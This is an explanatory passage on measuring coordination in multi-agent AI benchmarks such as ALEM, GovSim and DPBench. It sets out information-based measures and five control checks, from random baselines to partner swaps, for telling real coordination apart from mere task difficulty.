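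Reducing the data makes the calculation possible but discards detail. With two categories, an agent that corrects an error by the right amount may look the same as one that overcorrects. Large teams are also a problem for methods that separate what agents know individually, what they know in common and what emerges only when their information is combined. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that a full breakdown is impractical for six or more variables. Researchers can examine pairs or groups of three instead, but may miss a pattern that involves the whole team.

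### What ALEM's designers found

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* applies the measures to its own benchmark, ALEM, the survival game with adjustable joint tasks. An appendix compares agents trained by reinforcement learning in four versions of the game.

| Measure | One agent | Several agents | Roles added | Full game, Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-action relevance | 0.355 | 0.372 | 0.437 | 0.641 |
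| Private information flow | – | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.609 |
| Same-moment coupling | – | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| Directed action information | – | 0.319 | 0.406 | 0.613 |

Every measure rises as the designers add roles and joint tasks. They conclude that these additions make agents depend on one another and don't merely make the game harder. The direction of the results supports this conclusion, especially the near doubling of directed action information between the second version and the full game. The effect of adding roles is less certain, because the results varied a lot between training runs.

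History-action relevance is weak evidence of coordination here, since it was already 0.355 for an agent playing alone. A useful control would make the game harder in some other way, such as with stronger monsters, and check that the remaining measures do not change. The designers ran this analysis only on Easy and without significance tests. It also covers only trained agents, so for language models, the sharp drop in coordination scores when they couldn't exchange messages is still better evidence.

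### Five checks for any benchmark

Most readers of a benchmark paper can't calculate mutual information, but they can look for simpler comparisons that complement the solo baseline and the communication ablation.

| Check | Result that counts against the benchmark | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline: agents choose among legal actions at random | They score about as well as the tested agents | The score doesn't measure skill of any kind |
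| No memory: agents receive only the current observation | They score as well as agents with memory | Nobody needs to remember what a partner did or promised |
| Fixed plan: agents replay a successful run's actions in new runs | They still succeed | Nobody needs to respond to a partner during the test |
| Fully informed planner: one program sees everything and controls everyone | Separate agents without messages match a near-perfect planner, or the planner fails too | Dividing the knowledge and decisions costs nothing, or the task is too hard for any team |
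| Unfamiliar partners: a different agent takes over one position | The other agents' own results don't change, even if the newcomer stands still | The agents don't depend on one another |

A hard task can pass several of these checks without requiring coordination. For example, two cooks might work in separate kitchens where new orders arrive at random. Random actions serve few soups, a fixed plan cooks the wrong ones, and a cook who must keep track of earlier orders needs memory. The task is demanding for each cook, but two other checks show that it doesn't require coordination. The planner can do no better than two good cooks who never communicate. And when one cook stands still, the team's total falls but the other cook serves exactly as many soups as before, whereas in Forced Coordination that cook would serve none.

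A random baseline helps interpret individual scores as well as whole benchmarks. In DPBench, for example, random agents deadlocked less often than most of the language models, so avoiding deadlock on that benchmark isn't proof of coordination.

Removing memory from language models takes some care. ALEM took away the agents' private notes, but the agents could still see their last eight turns. A full test would remove those turns too, and would check that agents still receive the rules and the state of any unfinished joint task. Without that information, agents might score lower only because they no longer know what they are supposed to do.

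SMAC's soldiers train together, so they can settle on a fixed plan over millions of training steps. Language models usually start a test without any such practice, so agreeing on a plan can itself require coordination. In GovSim's fishery, five agents can follow a fixed plan of taking 10 tons each a month without looking at the lake or responding to one another. But each agent can also work out this plan alone from the rules, so following it doesn't show that the agents can agree on one. This fits Piatti and colleagues' finding that a solo reasoning test accounted for most of the differences between models.

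A planner is most informative when it is known to be optimal, like the solver that calculates the best schedules in CalBench. ALEM's scripted policy, which knows the whole map, controls all three agents and tries out its next move in a copy of the game. On Easy, it earned 36.5% of the coordination points, about twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's 18.0%, which suggests there is room for better teamwork. On Hard, its overall score was 11.4%, below Gemini's 15.4%. The policy was evidently far from optimal there, so its low score doesn't rule out gains from better coordination between separate agents.

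Testing a team with unfamiliar partners can also show that it relied on habits it developed in training. In 2025, Tessera and colleagues built a game in which four agents score by predicting one another's actions. Agents that received no observations learned to act predictably and did almost as well as agents that could see, with average scores of 8.9 to 9.2 compared with 9.6 to 10.0. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed unfamiliar cycles of actions, scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8, whether or not the agents could see.

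This drop shows that the agents depended on their partners, but that the original test did not require them to learn about a partner. When agents trained with the cycling partners from the start, those with memory learned to predict them, while agents without observations failed. The partners began at a random point in their cycle each time, so agents could not rely on a fixed convention and had to adapt to their partners.

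A fair partner swap should change the partner's habits and little else. ALEM's mixed teams are only a partial example, because their members also differ in skill. Role assignment can matter too. A team of one Gemini and two Gemma models had a coordination score of 5.0% with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% after all three models rotated roles so that Gemini was the miner. A benchmark that swaps partners should therefore keep roles fixed and choose newcomers that do equally well in their own teams. If the score still falls, unfamiliarity is a much more likely cause than a weaker teammate.
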